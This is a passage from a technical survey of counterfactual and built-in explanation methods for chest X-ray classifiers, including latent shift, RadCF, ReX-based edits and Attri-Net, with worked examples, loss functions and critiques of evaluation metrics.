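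Both measures moved in the direction a radiologist would expect. On average, the ratio rose when the generator turned a negative film positive for cardiomegaly and fell when it turned a positive film negative. The score for a healthy recess fell when effusion appeared and rose when it vanished. Paired t-tests gave p-values of about 0.0001 or less in all four comparisons. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but with many films even a small shift can produce a low p-value.

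A counterfactual gives the reader a second film to compare with the original. Suppose the original shows a heart 15 centimeters wide in a chest 28 centimeters wide, a ratio of 0.54, and the counterfactual shows a heart 13 centimeters wide, a ratio of 0.46. The two films show that the classifier's decision changed along with the width of the heart, and that the width changed by 2 centimeters. A saliency map comes with only the original film, so it could highlight the heart but not show either change.

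Clinical measurements of this kind detect only what someone has thought to measure. Singla and colleagues defined a measure for effusion but not for edema, although the two are their leading example of findings that share a location. The cardiothoracic ratio could also change even if the classifier doesn't use heart width, because wide hearts usually occur with whatever it does use. The generator learns from real films that the classifier rated highly, and if these tend to show wide hearts, it will probably draw wide hearts.

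The change can also be described in words. The method in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) starts from a film with no finding and searches a list of text concepts for those that would lead the classifier to report a disease. For cardiomegaly, the top concepts included a larger cardiac diameter and a higher cardiothoracic ratio. A reader doesn't have to spot the difference between two films, but the method can name only concepts on its list.

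### The latent shift method

Training a GAN is slow and often unstable, and a generator trained for one classifier doesn't serve another. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, replaced it with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. The encoder $E$ turns film $x$ into a latent code $z=E(x)$, and the decoder $D$ turns the code back into a film. Cohen and colleagues train the autoencoder without any reference to the classifier. To explain a prediction $f$ for a finding, they then compute

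$$z_\lambda = z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z},\qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda)$$

The derivative gives the direction in latent space that increases the prediction fastest. A positive $\lambda$ exaggerates the finding and a negative $\lambda$ reduces it. Decoding the latent codes for several values of $\lambda$ produces a short animation, or GIF, which gives the method its name.

Adversarial attacks also use the gradient. The main difference is that they change pixels directly, and because each pixel can change independently, the result is usually invisible noise. Counterfactual generation instead changes the image's latent representation, which then passes through a decoder that has learned to produce only images resembling chest X-rays.

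The worked example shows how counterfactual images separate findings that share a location. Suppose the latent code has only two numbers, the average strengths of the meniscus and the haze. The class weights then give the direction in which to shift the code. The table shows the result of shifting it until the probability of the target finding reaches 0.50.

| Shift | Meniscus | Haze | Effusion | Edema |
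|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Lower the effusion score | 0.52 | 1.15 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Lower the edema score | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Lower the effusion score minus the edema score | 0.38 | 1.88 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The first shift removes about half of the meniscus and barely changes the haze. The shift for edema removes more than half of the haze and only an eighth of the meniscus. A reader who saw the two resulting films could tell the findings apart, even though their Grad-CAM maps have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The shift in the last row replaces meniscus with haze, which answers the question "why effusion rather than edema?" Cohen and colleagues didn't test such contrasts, but the formula allows them, since $f$ can be any differentiable function of the film.

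The result depends heavily on the size of the latent code. With a large code, Cohen and colleagues saw spotty changes that didn't clearly alter the disease. With a smaller one, the size of the heart changed smoothly, but codes that were too small lost details such as the ribs. They settled on a code of 4,608 numbers. Larger codes gave difference maps that overlapped better with radiologists' boxes, but the animations looked worse. This is another reason to doubt that overlap with a box measures the quality of an explanation.

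The method may not reverse the classifier's decision. Cohen and colleagues choose the range of $\lambda$ so that the prediction falls by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other. A film rated 0.9 may therefore still be positive at the end of the animation, in which case the method hasn't produced a counterfactual in the strict sense. The animation also starts from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the film, which has already lost some detail.

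Latent shift can use the same autoencoder with any differentiable classifier, so it can compare classifiers on one film. In one example of cardiomegaly, one classifier responded mainly to the right side of the heart and another to both sides. Cohen and colleagues also ran a test with randomized weights like that of Arun and colleagues. The latent shift maps changed faster than those from the gradient methods tested, and the guided backpropagation maps changed little.

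Other researchers tie the latent space to the classifier and lose some of this flexibility. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) builds on StyleEx, which trains an image generator with a latent space specific to one classifier.

### Diffusion and flow models

Newer generators, such as diffusion models, produce sharper images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can turn a noisy version of a film into a clean one in many small steps, which a text prompt can guide. *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* describes a model that takes a film with a lung opacity and the prompt "normal chest x-ray", and produces a healthy version of the film in 75 steps. Subtracting one film from the other gives a map of the abnormality.

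This procedure doesn't use a classifier. The result shows how a healthy version of the film might look, which may be useful to a doctor, but it doesn't explain why any particular classifier reported an opacity. Other diffusion methods use a classifier's gradient to steer the removal of noise. According to *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (Maksudov, Curran and Mileo, 2025), these methods can produce better and more complex changes than a straight step in a latent space, but their guidance is harder to interpret.

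*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) presents RadCF, a model that estimates how a patient's chest X-ray would have looked under different circumstances. RadCF uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion that learns a continuous path between images and noise. An encoder first compresses the X-ray. The model then follows the path from the compressed X-ray to noise, using the actual age, sex, view and effusion status. To remove an effusion, it works back from the same noise with only the effusion status changed. Keeping the noise fixed is meant to preserve everything that makes the X-ray specific to that patient.

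They compared RadCF with three other generators, including a hierarchical variational autoencoder (HVAE), which has several layers of latent codes. The results below are for changing the effusion status. A separate classifier checked whether the effusion had changed and whether the patient's apparent sex had stayed the same. The third column gives the LPIPS distance between a film and the version the model returns when asked to change nothing. The last column gives KID, a measure of realism related to FID. Lower values are better for both LPIPS and KID.

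| Generator | Effusion changed | Sex preserved | Error without a change | KID (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HVAE | 0.991 | 0.771 | 0.045 | 12.82 |
| Diffusion | 0.338 | 0.977 | 0.032 | 1.61 |
| Flow on full images | 0.497 | 0.977 | 0.011 | 1.24 |
| RadCF | 0.659 | 0.968 | 0.017 | 0.83 |

The HVAE almost always changed the effusion, but its images were by far the least realistic, and almost a quarter of them changed the patient's apparent sex. The diffusion model preserved the patient but usually failed to change the effusion. RadCF offered the best compromise, though a third of its edits failed. Singla and colleagues reported a much higher validity for effusion, 0.97, but they had trained their generator to produce the desired output from the same classifier they later used to evaluate its images. RadCF was evaluated with a classifier that was not used in its training.

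A researcher can also examine a classifier with a generator that doesn't use it, by making a specific change to an image and checking whether the classifier's decision reverses, rather than searching for a change that reverses it. Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers on data in which effusion was linked, to a different degree for each classifier, to whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or from behind. They then used RadCF to switch the beam direction in the images. The share of effusion predictions that changed rose from 11% without the artificial link to 47% with the strongest one. On real films, the AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the shortcut as clearly. However, this approach finds only shortcuts that the researcher already suspects and that the generator can edit.

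### Concept vectors

Maksudov and colleagues use the simple autoencoder again but choose the direction differently. They encode 250 films labeled with a finding and 250 without it, then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of latent codes. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's dividing plane. Adding it to a film's code should exaggerate the finding, and subtracting it should reduce the finding.

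Concept vectors from different datasets are partly aligned. For atelectasis, the average vectors from ChestX-ray8 and CheXpert had a cosine similarity of 0.41, compared with about zero for random vectors. But the images were less convincing. Maksudov and colleagues measured the intersection over union between difference maps and radiologists' bounding boxes, using latent shift as the baseline. The concept vectors in this table come from ChestX-ray8.

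| | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent shift | 0.096 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Average concept vector | 0.039 | 0.363 | 0.050 |

The concept vector did better only for cardiomegaly. Maksudov and colleagues suggest this is because the autoencoder reproduces small features poorly, and because small findings appear in different places on different films, while the heart is always in about the same place. Changes in location matter because the method adds the same vector to every film, whereas latent shift computes a new direction for each.

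A more basic problem with using the direction to explain a classifier is that the direction comes from the dataset's labels, so it would be the same for a good classifier, a bad one, or none at all. Diseases also often occur together, so a vector that separates films with effusion from the rest may include signs of other diseases. Other researchers introduced concept vectors to measure how much a chosen concept influences a classifier's predictions, and that use would tell us something about the classifier.

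### Counterfactuals without a generator

Two methods avoid generators by reusing parts of real images. In one, by Guo and colleagues, a segmentation program outlines structures such as the left ventricle in an MRI scan of the heart, and a user replaces one of them with the same structure from another patient. If the classifier's prediction changes, the replacement must have caused the change. Two medical experts who tried the method found it helpful for reasoning about the classifier, but they doubted that the combined scans were plausible, since the parts of a heart depend on one another in shape and function.

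The method that Kelly and colleagues published in September 2026 takes its material from the classifier's own explanations. It starts with ReX, a program that covers different combinations of image regions and records which combinations leave the classifier's decision intact. By dividing the important regions further and further, ReX ranks the pixels and extracts a small set that is sufficient for the decision. A "complete" explanation must also be necessary, meaning that the decision changes when the program covers those pixels. Kelly and colleagues compute such explanations for all the positive training images in advance. For an image that the classifier rates negative, the algorithm then works as follows:

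1. It finds the most similar positive image and looks up its explanation.
2. It collects the brightness values of the pixels in that explanation.
3. It places a small rectangle on the negative image, at the position of the explanation in the positive one.
4. It moves each pixel in the rectangle a little toward the nearest of the collected values and reruns the classifier.
5. If the decision stays the same, it takes larger steps, and if these fail too, it enlarges the rectangle.
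6. When the decision changes, it smooths the edges and returns the image.

The procedure involves no randomness and no additional training. A doctor can also choose which part of the image to change, for instance to test whether changing one structure is enough to reverse the classifier's decision.

Kelly and colleagues tested it on 560 brain MRI images and 277 photographs of skin lesions, using an existing classifier for each set. They compared it with a diffusion model and with *GANterfactual* (2022), which uses a GAN. The version based on complete explanations reversed 85% of the classifier's decisions on the brain images within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and 67% on the skin images within a distance of 0.48. It outperformed the two generators at small distances, but when larger distances were allowed, the generators reversed more decisions on the skin images by changing much more of the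 picture. The GAN also turned different patients into very similar images, which suggests it had learned to make the same change for everyone.

The comparison favors the new method in two ways. First, it measures success by how close the edited image is to the original, and the new algorithm starts with the smallest edit and stops as soon as the decision changes. Second, the generators had little training data. The brain images came from 110 patients, and the skin dataset contained 1,250 photographs, whereas Singla and colleagues used at least 25,000 films for each finding.

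The study also did not include chest X-rays, where the method might have trouble telling diseases apart. The algorithm transfers brightness values but not their spatial arrangement. Effusion and edema both make the lower lung whiter, so the edit for either finding could be a pale patch in the same place. It would lose the curved meniscus that distinguishes effusion from edema.

### Realism or fidelity to the classifier

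These methods differ most in how much the classifier influences the image, and this determines what the image can explain.

| Method | Role of the classifier | Question the image answers |
|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | Guides the training of the generator | How might this film look if the classifier rated the finding at $q$? |
| Latent shift | Supplies the direction of change | Which visible change moves the prediction fastest? |
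| Kelly and colleagues | Supplies the pixel values and checks each edit | How small an edit makes the classifier report disease? |
| CycleGAN | None | How might this film look in the other group? |
| Prompted diffusion | None | How might a normal version of this film look? |
| Concept vectors | None | What sets films with this label apart from the others? |
| Xing and colleagues | None | How might this patient have looked without the finding? |

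Researchers disagree about whether an image that explains a classifier must also be realistic. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (2020), an earlier paper from Singla's group, argues for realism on the grounds that an explanation should depend on the data as well as the classifier, because implausible images are of little use to physicians. In *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), Murtaza also argues for realism, because the smallest change that reverses a decision often produces an unbelievable image, while a believable one lets a doctor compare the scan with what it should look like.

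Kelly and colleagues object that using a generator means explaining one black box with another. If a counterfactual shows a smaller heart, that change may have been needed to lower the classifier's score, or the generator may have added it because real films with a low score tend to have small hearts. They consider realism unnecessary for checking a classifier and possibly harmful, since a realistic image can hide the evidence the classifier uses. The person checking the system needs to know if a tiny, medically meaningless edit is enough to produce a diagnosis of cancer.

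Realism alone is not enough, because CycleGAN produced the most realistic images in Singla and colleagues' comparison but failed to reverse about half of the classifier's decisions. Fidelity to the classifier alone is not enough either, because adversarial attacks follow the classifier's gradient exactly but produce changes that nobody can interpret.

Requiring the counterfactual to keep the patient's other features raises a similar problem, because someone has to decide in advance which features count as "other". Singla and colleagues use a reconstruction loss that encourages the generator to preserve pacemakers. If a classifier used the pacemaker as a shortcut for cardiomegaly, this loss would make the shortcut less likely to appear in the counterfactual, so they had to test for it separately by removing the pacemaker from real films.

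An auditor testing whether a classifier is fragile needs the smallest edit that changes its prediction, even if the result looks odd. A doctor checking whether the classifier distinguishes effusion from edema by the right signs, however, needs a realistic image in which to recognize a meniscus or a haze. The classifier must also have shaped that image, or the signs might come from the generator alone. Singla and colleagues' generator and latent shift both partly meet these two conditions, but neither can fully separate the classifier's influence from that of the network that generates the image. Attri-Net instead makes the generator part of the classifier.

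## Attri-Net, a classifier built on class-specific counterfactuals

Sun and colleagues designed Attri-Net to compute, for each finding, the change that would remove it from the image, and then to predict the finding from that change alone.

Attri-Net's designers rejected post-hoc explanation partly because nothing guarantees that it describes what the classifier did, and partly because the maps for different findings looked similar. Most visual explanation methods had been developed for images with a single label. Different methods also gave different explanations for the same film and the same ResNet50, so a doctor's impression of the classifier would depend on which method the developer chose. Attri-Net follows Rudin's advice to build models that people can understand from the start, and it uses counterfactual images to do so.

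### From the film to the prediction

For finding $c$, a network $M_c$ takes the film $x$ and returns a difference map of the same size. Adding the map to the film gives the counterfactual image:

$$\hat{x}=x+M_c(x)$$

The counterfactual should look like a film without the finding. If the film shows an effusion, the map has to darken the fluid and restore the sharp costophrenic angle. If there is no effusion, the map should be almost blank. Attri-Net only removes findings, whereas Singla and colleagues' generator can also add them.

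A single network produces the maps for all findings. It receives a code for the target class, which changes how its normalization layers rescale the feature maps. Sun and colleagues first tried a network that returned all the maps at once, but it separated the findings poorly. Because the code selects one class at a time, checking an image for five findings takes five passes through the network.

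The second part of the model is a logistic regression. It divides the difference map into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, averages each block and forms a weighted sum:

$$y^c=\sum_{i,j}w^c_{ij}\,\bar M^c_{ij}$$

Here $\bar M^c_{ij}$ is the average of the map in block $(i,j)$ and $w^c_{ij}$ is the learned weight of that block. The sigmoid turns the class score $y^c$ into a probability. A film of 320 by 320 pixels has 10 by 10 blocks, so each prediction depends on 100 block averages.

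For a small constructed example, suppose that there are only four blocks and that the map for effusion darkens the lower two:

$$\bar M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-0.5&-0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\-4&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The lower left block contributes 2.0 to the class score and the lower right block 0.2. The total of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90, and anyone with the map and the weights can check the calculation. The published formula has no constant term, so a blank map gives a probability of exactly 0.5. For each finding, Sun and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on validation films.

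Averaging each block discards the shape of the change. If a meniscus and a patch of haze need the same average darkening in a block, the logistic regression receives the same number for both. A reader can see the difference in the counterfactual image, but the regression uses only the place and amount of change. The model can still distinguish effusion from edema because each finding has its own map, so the distinction depends entirely on the network that draws the maps.

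### The four losses

Sun and colleagues train the network that draws the maps by minimizing a weighted sum of four losses, added up over the findings:

$$\min_M\;\sum_c\; 100\,L^c_{\text{cls}}+L^c_{\text{adv}}+100\,L^c_{\text{reg}}+0.01\,L^c_{\text{ctr}}$$

The classification loss $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the same cross-entropy that ordinary chest X-ray classifiers use. Its gradient passes through the logistic regression into the map network, which learns to produce maps that a linear model can classify.

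The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ makes the counterfactuals realistic:

$$L^c_{\text{adv}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x:\,t^c=1}\big[D_c(x+M_c(x))\big]$$

The discriminator $D_c$ trains alongside the map network and learns to give high values to real films without the finding and low values to altered films. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over films labeled with the finding. The loss falls when the discriminator gives the altered films high values.

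The sparsity loss $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalizes every change to a pixel:

$$L^c_{\text{reg}}=2\,\mathbb{E}_{x:\,t^c=0}\|M_c(x)\|_1+\mathbb{E}_{x:\,t^c=1}\|M_c(x)\|_1$$

$\|M_c(x)\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the map. The penalty for a change is twice as large on a film without the finding, where there should be nothing to remove.

The center loss $L_{\text{ctr}}$ pulls each map toward one of two learned prototypes, one for films with the finding and one for films without it. This makes the two groups of maps easier to separate.

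None of these losses tests validity, which would require feeding the counterfactual image back into the model to check that the prediction changes. The discriminator tests whether the image resembles films without the finding. Attri-Net's images are therefore counterfactuals with respect to the labels in the training data, but they might not reverse the model's own decision.

### Accuracy and class sensitivity

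Sun and colleagues compared Attri-Net with a ResNet50 and with CoDA-Nets (Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks), which also build the explanation into the model. A CoDA-Net computes new weights for each image so that the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and each pixel's contribution to that sum serves as the explanation. The table also includes Cohen and colleagues' latent shift method, applied to the ResNet50. Class sensitivity is the score from the grid test, where 0.25 means equal attribution on films with and without the finding.

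| | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ResNet50 | 0.773 | 0.745 | 0.899 |
| AUC, CoDA-Nets | 0.766 | 0.773 | 0.932 |
| AUC, Attri-Net | 0.741 | 0.776 | 0.941 |
| Class sensitivity, latent shift | 0.275 | 0.582 | 0.440 |
| Class sensitivity, CoDA-Nets | 0.358 | 0.414 | 0.446 |
| Class sensitivity, Attri-Net | 0.488 | 0.616 | 0.551 |

Attri-Net was less accurate than the ResNet50 on CheXpert and more accurate on the other two datasets. The AUCs are single values without error ranges, so they are better evidence that the design loses little accuracy than that it improves accuracy.

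Attri-Net's class sensitivity on VinDr-CXR corresponds to a positive film having 3.7 times the attribution of an average negative one, compared with 2.4 times for CoDA-Nets. Its lead over the best post-hoc method was sometimes small, as on CheXpert, where SHAP scored only 0.013 lower.

Comparing the maps for different findings on the same film is a better test of whether a method tells diseases apart. In Sun and colleagues' examples, Attri-Net's maps marked different anatomical regions for different findings, while CoDA-Net's maps looked much the same for every finding. The researchers didn't measure this difference.

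### Where the gain in class sensitivity comes from

Sun and colleagues added the losses one at a time on VinDr-CXR to find out what each contributes. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on ChestX-ray8 in *Attri-Net*, an extended version of the work.

| Losses | VinDr-CXR: AUC | VinDr-CXR: class sensitivity | ChestX-ray8: AUC | ChestX-ray8: class sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
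| Classification only | 0.934 | 0.252 | 0.756 | 0.436 |
| Plus adversarial | 0.944 | 0.160 | 0.765 | 0.665 |
| Plus sparsity | 0.940 | 0.526 | 0.778 | 0.954 |
| Plus center | 0.941 | 0.551 | 0.779 | 0.951 |

With the classification loss alone, the VinDr-CXR model was already accurate, but its maps were as strong on films without the finding as on films with it. This may be because the formula has no constant. The model needs a negative class score to predict absence confidently, and a blank map can't produce one. If the test ignores signs, a map that gives a score of 3 for "present" contains as much attribution as the opposite map, which gives −3 for "absent".

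Adding the adversarial loss lowered the score to 0.160. This loss applies only to films with the finding, so it doesn't restrain the maps for films without it. Adding the sparsity loss, which does, raised the score to 0.526. The whole advantage over the CoDA-Nets on VinDr-CXR therefore depends on the sparsity loss.

None of the competing methods was trained with a penalty as close to what the grid test rewards. A fairer comparison would train the rival model with a similar penalty, or give Attri-Net equal penalties for both kinds of film. The published experiments remove the whole loss, so they can't show whether the gain comes from sparsity in general or from the double penalty.

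The result isn't entirely circular, because the test uses films the model was not trained on. To leave a new film nearly blank, the network must detect that the finding is absent, but the AUC already measures this ability. A model that multiplied one fixed pattern by the predicted probability of each finding would produce maps of exactly the same shape for effusion and edema. With a probability of 0.9 on the positive film and 0.1 on each negative one, it would still score 0.9/1.2 = 0.75, more than Attri-Net achieved on any dataset in 2023.

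The 2024 scores are much higher, at 0.684 on CheXpert, 0.951 on ChestX-ray8 and 0.862 on VinDr-CXR, but Sun and colleagues had also changed the explanation. They now multiply the difference map by the logistic regression weights and keep only the positive values. Before they remove the negative values, the weighted map adds up to the class score, apart from a constant factor. They also build the grids from the films that the model classifies most confidently. If the positive film has a class score of 3, the negative films have scores of −3, and no map mixes positive and negative values, then the negative films lose all their attribution and the grid scores exactly 1, so the test mostly repeats what the classifier's confidence already showed.

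Dropping the negative values also makes the displayed map less exact. If the contributions are 0.5 in one half of a block and −0.5 in the other, the block adds nothing to the class score, but half of it still appears bright.

### Whether the map is the decision mechanism

Sun and colleagues argue that models like Attri-Net are faithful by definition "because the explanation is the decision mechanism". This is true of the logistic regression, whose inputs and weights are all visible. But the network that draws the maps has twelve convolutional stages, and nobody can tell from them why it made a particular change. In the example above, the map darkened the lower left block. The network might have made this change because it detected a meniscus, or because it detected a side marker and had learned to darken the costophrenic angle in response. The map, the contributions and the probability of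 0.90 would be the same in either case.

When a network that produces explanations is trained together with the classifier that reads them, it can learn to encode the answer in the explanation. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this for models in which a selector picks the important pixels and a predictor receives only those pixels. One such model, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel per image. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

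To expose such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on randomly chosen parts of images, so that it couldn't learn the selector's code. The evaluator reached 11.4% accuracy on the digits from the same single pixels, barely better than guessing. They then used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them with cardiomegaly. L2X classified 75% of the test films correctly, but the evaluator managed only 54% when given L2X's selections. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 films by whether they gave enough information to diagnose cardiomegaly. L2X came last on average, and a method that trains the predictor separately came first.

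Attri-Net draws changes instead of selecting pixels, so these results don't transfer to it directly. But it shares the risky arrangement, because its map network and logistic regression train together on the classification loss. The first row of the ablation fits this concern, since an AUC of 0.934 with a class sensitivity of 0.252 shows that the model can predict well without readable maps. The adversarial and sparsity losses favor realistic, sparse changes, which leaves less room for arbitrary codes but doesn't rule them out. An independent evaluator like Jethani and colleagues' would be a good test of the finished model.

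MedicalPatchNet, a classifier by Wienholt and colleagues, scores 64 patches of the film separately, which gives a stronger guarantee about location. Each patch's score depends only on the pixels in that patch, so a marker in one corner can't raise the score of a patch at the costophrenic angle. However, each score still comes from a deep network, and the model doesn't show what the patch would look like without the finding.

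A more direct check is to plant a shortcut and see whether the explanation reveals it. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark edge to CheXpert films and trained classifiers for cardiomegaly on them. They varied the share of positive films with the artifact from 0 to 100%. They examined only films on which the artifact reversed the prediction, so they knew the classifier relied on it.

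Attri-Net and SHAP revealed the artifacts best among six methods, but only Attri-Net marked the vertical lines clearly enough that a person could recognize them. In the examples, SHAP tended to mark only the artifact, while Attri-Net also marked signs of cardiomegaly. These results are good evidence that Attri-Net's maps can expose a shortcut, though not that they always do. The other five methods explained a ResNet50, so part of the difference could come from the classifiers. The classifiers also had only one finding to detect, so they couldn't confuse two diseases.

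### Global explanations

The maps described so far each explain one prediction. The 2024 version also offers a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves across a whole dataset. It consists of the two prototypes from the center loss and the weights of the logistic regression. A developer can examine these before anyone uses the model on patients.

Sun and colleagues tested this by adding the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the CheXpert films with cardiomegaly. The text was clearly legible in the positive prototype for cardiomegaly, and 74.7% of the pixels it covered were among the strongest tenth of the prototype's pixels.

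The text also appeared faintly in the prototypes for edema, although the researchers had added it to films based only on the cardiomegaly label. They attribute this to the link between the two diseases. Films with edema often also show an enlarged heart, so many of them carried the text. The experiment shows on a small scale how a multi-label classifier can use evidence for one finding to predict another.

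### Guidance toward annotated regions

The second addition is a fifth loss, which uses regions marked by radiologists:

$$L^c_{\text{guid}}=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\,|M_c(x)_{ij}|}{\sum_{i,j}|M_c(x)_{ij}|}$$

The sums run over the pixels, and $G_{ij}$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside it. The loss is therefore the share of the map that lies outside the region. Most films have no markings, so Sun and colleagues combined all the training boxes for a finding into one typical region and used it for the unmarked films. For two findings without boxes in ChestX-ray8, they used a square that covers 88% of the film and so hardly restricts the map.

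The localization score is the share of attribution that falls inside the radiologists' markings. The comparison includes B-cos networks, a newer and more general version of CoDA-Nets.

| | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.278 | 0.067 |
| B-cos network | 0.259 | 0.235 | 0.089 |
| Attri-Net | 0.207 | 0.158 | 0.075 |
| Attri-Net, guided mostly by typical regions | 0.400 | 0.327 | 0.156 |
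| Attri-Net, guided by individual boxes | – | – | 0.204 |

Without guidance, Attri-Net located the findings less well than the B-cos network on every dataset, despite its much higher class sensitivity. For effusion on CheXpert, only 9% of its attribution fell inside the outlines, less than for any other method. The sparsity loss seems to contribute to the poor localization. On ChestX-ray8, adding it raised class sensitivity from 0.665 to 0.954 but lowered the share of attribution inside the boxes from 0.211 to 0.178. In the 2023 paper, Sun and colleagues suggested that the attribution outside the boxes might mark further effects of a disease that radiologists hadn't been asked to annotate. Another possibility is that the model was using signs of other diseases, as it did with the text in the edema prototypes.

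Guidance roughly doubled the share inside the markings. Here too, the loss and the test measure almost the same thing, though the model had not seen the test images. Some of the gain may come from learning where a disease usually appears, which Arun and colleagues found to be a strong baseline. On ChestX-ray8, the share rose from 0.343 to 0.733 for cardiomegaly, which always appears in about the same place, but only from 0.084 to 0.129 for effusion.

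The AUC fell slightly, for example from 0.873 to 0.848 on CheXpert, where the ResNet50 reached 0.875. Sun and colleagues suggest that the unguided model had been using features unrelated to the disease.

Guidance also removed the planted text from the cardiomegaly prototype. The share of the text's pixels among the strongest tenth fell from 74.7% to 0.2%. But the developer had to know where the shortcut was to draw a guidance region that excluded it. A prototype without the text also doesn't prove that the model ignores the text, since the map network could in principle still detect it and draw the change over the heart. Adding the text to new films and checking whether the predictions change would settle the question.

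### Related models from 2025 and 2026

Only the group that developed Attri-Net appears to have published tests of it. Newer work also builds the explanation into the classifier, but uses other kinds of explanation.

*CXR-LanIC* (2025) describes a classifier that, like Attri-Net, ends in a logistic regression. Its inputs are 5,000 patterns learned from the internal activity of a network, of which 15 to 30 are active on a typical film. Training selects 20 to 50 patterns for each of five diagnoses. The patterns keep features separate even when they occur in the same place, a distinction that a location map loses. The patterns don't have names yet. Having a language model write descriptions such as "enlarged cardiac silhouette" is future work, so for now a doctor would see a list of numbered patterns with example films.

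*WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) explains each finding in a sentence. To tie the sentence to the classifier, the method generates an image from the sentence and compares that image with the original film in the classifier's feature space. It can explain an existing classifier or train together with a new one, and joint training raised the AUC by 2.21%. As with Attri-Net, building in an explanation didn't have to reduce accuracy. But a matching image shows only that the sentence preserves information the classifier represents, and the classifier may not use all of that information for its decision.

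## Where counterfactual explanations fail

A counterfactual image does not necessarily show what separates one disease from another. In 2023, Sun and colleagues applied the grid test to latent shift, Cohen and colleagues' method of moving a film's latent code along the classifier's gradient. Latent shift scored 0.275 on CheXpert, 0.582 on ChestX-ray8 and 0.440 on VinDr-CXR. The CheXpert score is barely above the 0.25 expected from a method that doesn't distinguish films with the finding from films without it. Sun and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 on the official test sets, using the films that the classifier rated most confidently, and the scores were 0.300, 0.688 and 0.317.

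How latent shift chooses the size of its changes may lower these scores. It increases the shift until the prediction has fallen far enough, so a film without the finding can also change a lot, and its map then looks as strong as that of a film with the finding.

The grid test compares several films for one finding. For several findings on one film, the evidence is Sun and colleagues' observation in the 2024 paper that latent shift "consistently emphasized similar regions for different diseases". They didn't measure the overlap, but their main example comes from ChestX-ray8, where latent shift had its best grid scores in both years, so a good grid score evidently doesn't prevent the maps from overlapping.

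### Why the changes for two findings coincide

The difference map is part of the problem. For latent shift, it records each pixel's largest absolute change across the animation, but not whether the pixel became lighter or darker, or which feature the change belonged to. A reader who looks only at the difference maps can therefore only compare locations, as with saliency maps. In the worked example, the counterfactual for effusion removes mostly meniscus and the one for edema mostly haze, but both features are strongest in the lower left corner. If the brightness of each cell is the sum of the two features, the two difference maps have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the same as the Grad-CAM maps.

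The altered films can coincide too. Let $J$ be the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, which records how much each pixel changes when each number in the latent code changes. A small shift of size $\lambda$ toward a higher score for finding $c$ changes the film by $\Delta x$ and the score of another finding $d$ by $\Delta y^d$:

$$\Delta x\approx\lambda\,JJ^{\top}\nabla_x y^c,\qquad \Delta y^d\approx\lambda\,(\nabla_x y^d)^{\top}JJ^{\top}\,\nabla_x y^c$$

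Here $\nabla_x y^c$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. The product $JJ^{\top}$ doesn't depend on the classifier. It links two pixels strongly if the decoder tends to change them together, which may happen if they often varied together across the training films. Two findings can therefore change together because the classifier uses shared evidence for them, or because the decoder changes separate evidence together.

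In a constructed variant of the worked example, the decoder links meniscus and haze with a strength of 0.8, on a scale where a feature's link to itself is 1. Lowering the probability of effusion from 0.62 to 0.40 removes 77% of the meniscus and 53% of the haze. The probability of edema falls from 0.67 to 0.47, so the classifier no longer reports either finding. With a decoder that can change the two features separately, the same reduction removes 87% of the meniscus but only 14% of the haze, and the probability of edema falls only to 0.59.

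A GAN can learn such links from its discriminator. Suppose that 60% of the films rated positive for edema show an enlarged heart, compared with 20% of those rated negative. To make its positive films match the real ones, the generator has to enlarge the heart in half of the films where it was normal, since 20% plus half of 80% is 60%. It has to do this even if the classifier ignores the heart, so the altered films show what is associated with edema in the data. The reconstruction loss in the method by Singla and colleagues discourages such changes but doesn't rule them out.

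Kelly and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of images in a set, before and after each method altered them, and found that their GAN made different patients look more alike. The methods without a generator preserved the original spread. The diffusion model made the skin photographs more alike but the brain scans less alike. Kelly and colleagues add that shortcuts in the classifier may have made the GAN's problem worse.

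### Checking the side effects on other findings

A direct way to check whether a method separates the findings is to generate a counterfactual for each one and record how it changes the class scores of all of them. The results form a square table, with the intended changes on the diagonal and the side effects everywhere else. If the method separated the findings perfectly, every entry off the diagonal would be zero.

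The following table uses made-up numbers. It adds a third feature, heart width, to the worked example, and the classifier uses this feature only for cardiomegaly. The decoder links meniscus and haze with a strength of 0.8, haze and heart width with 0.6, and meniscus and heart width with 0.5. Each row shows what happens when latent shift lowers one finding's class score by 1.

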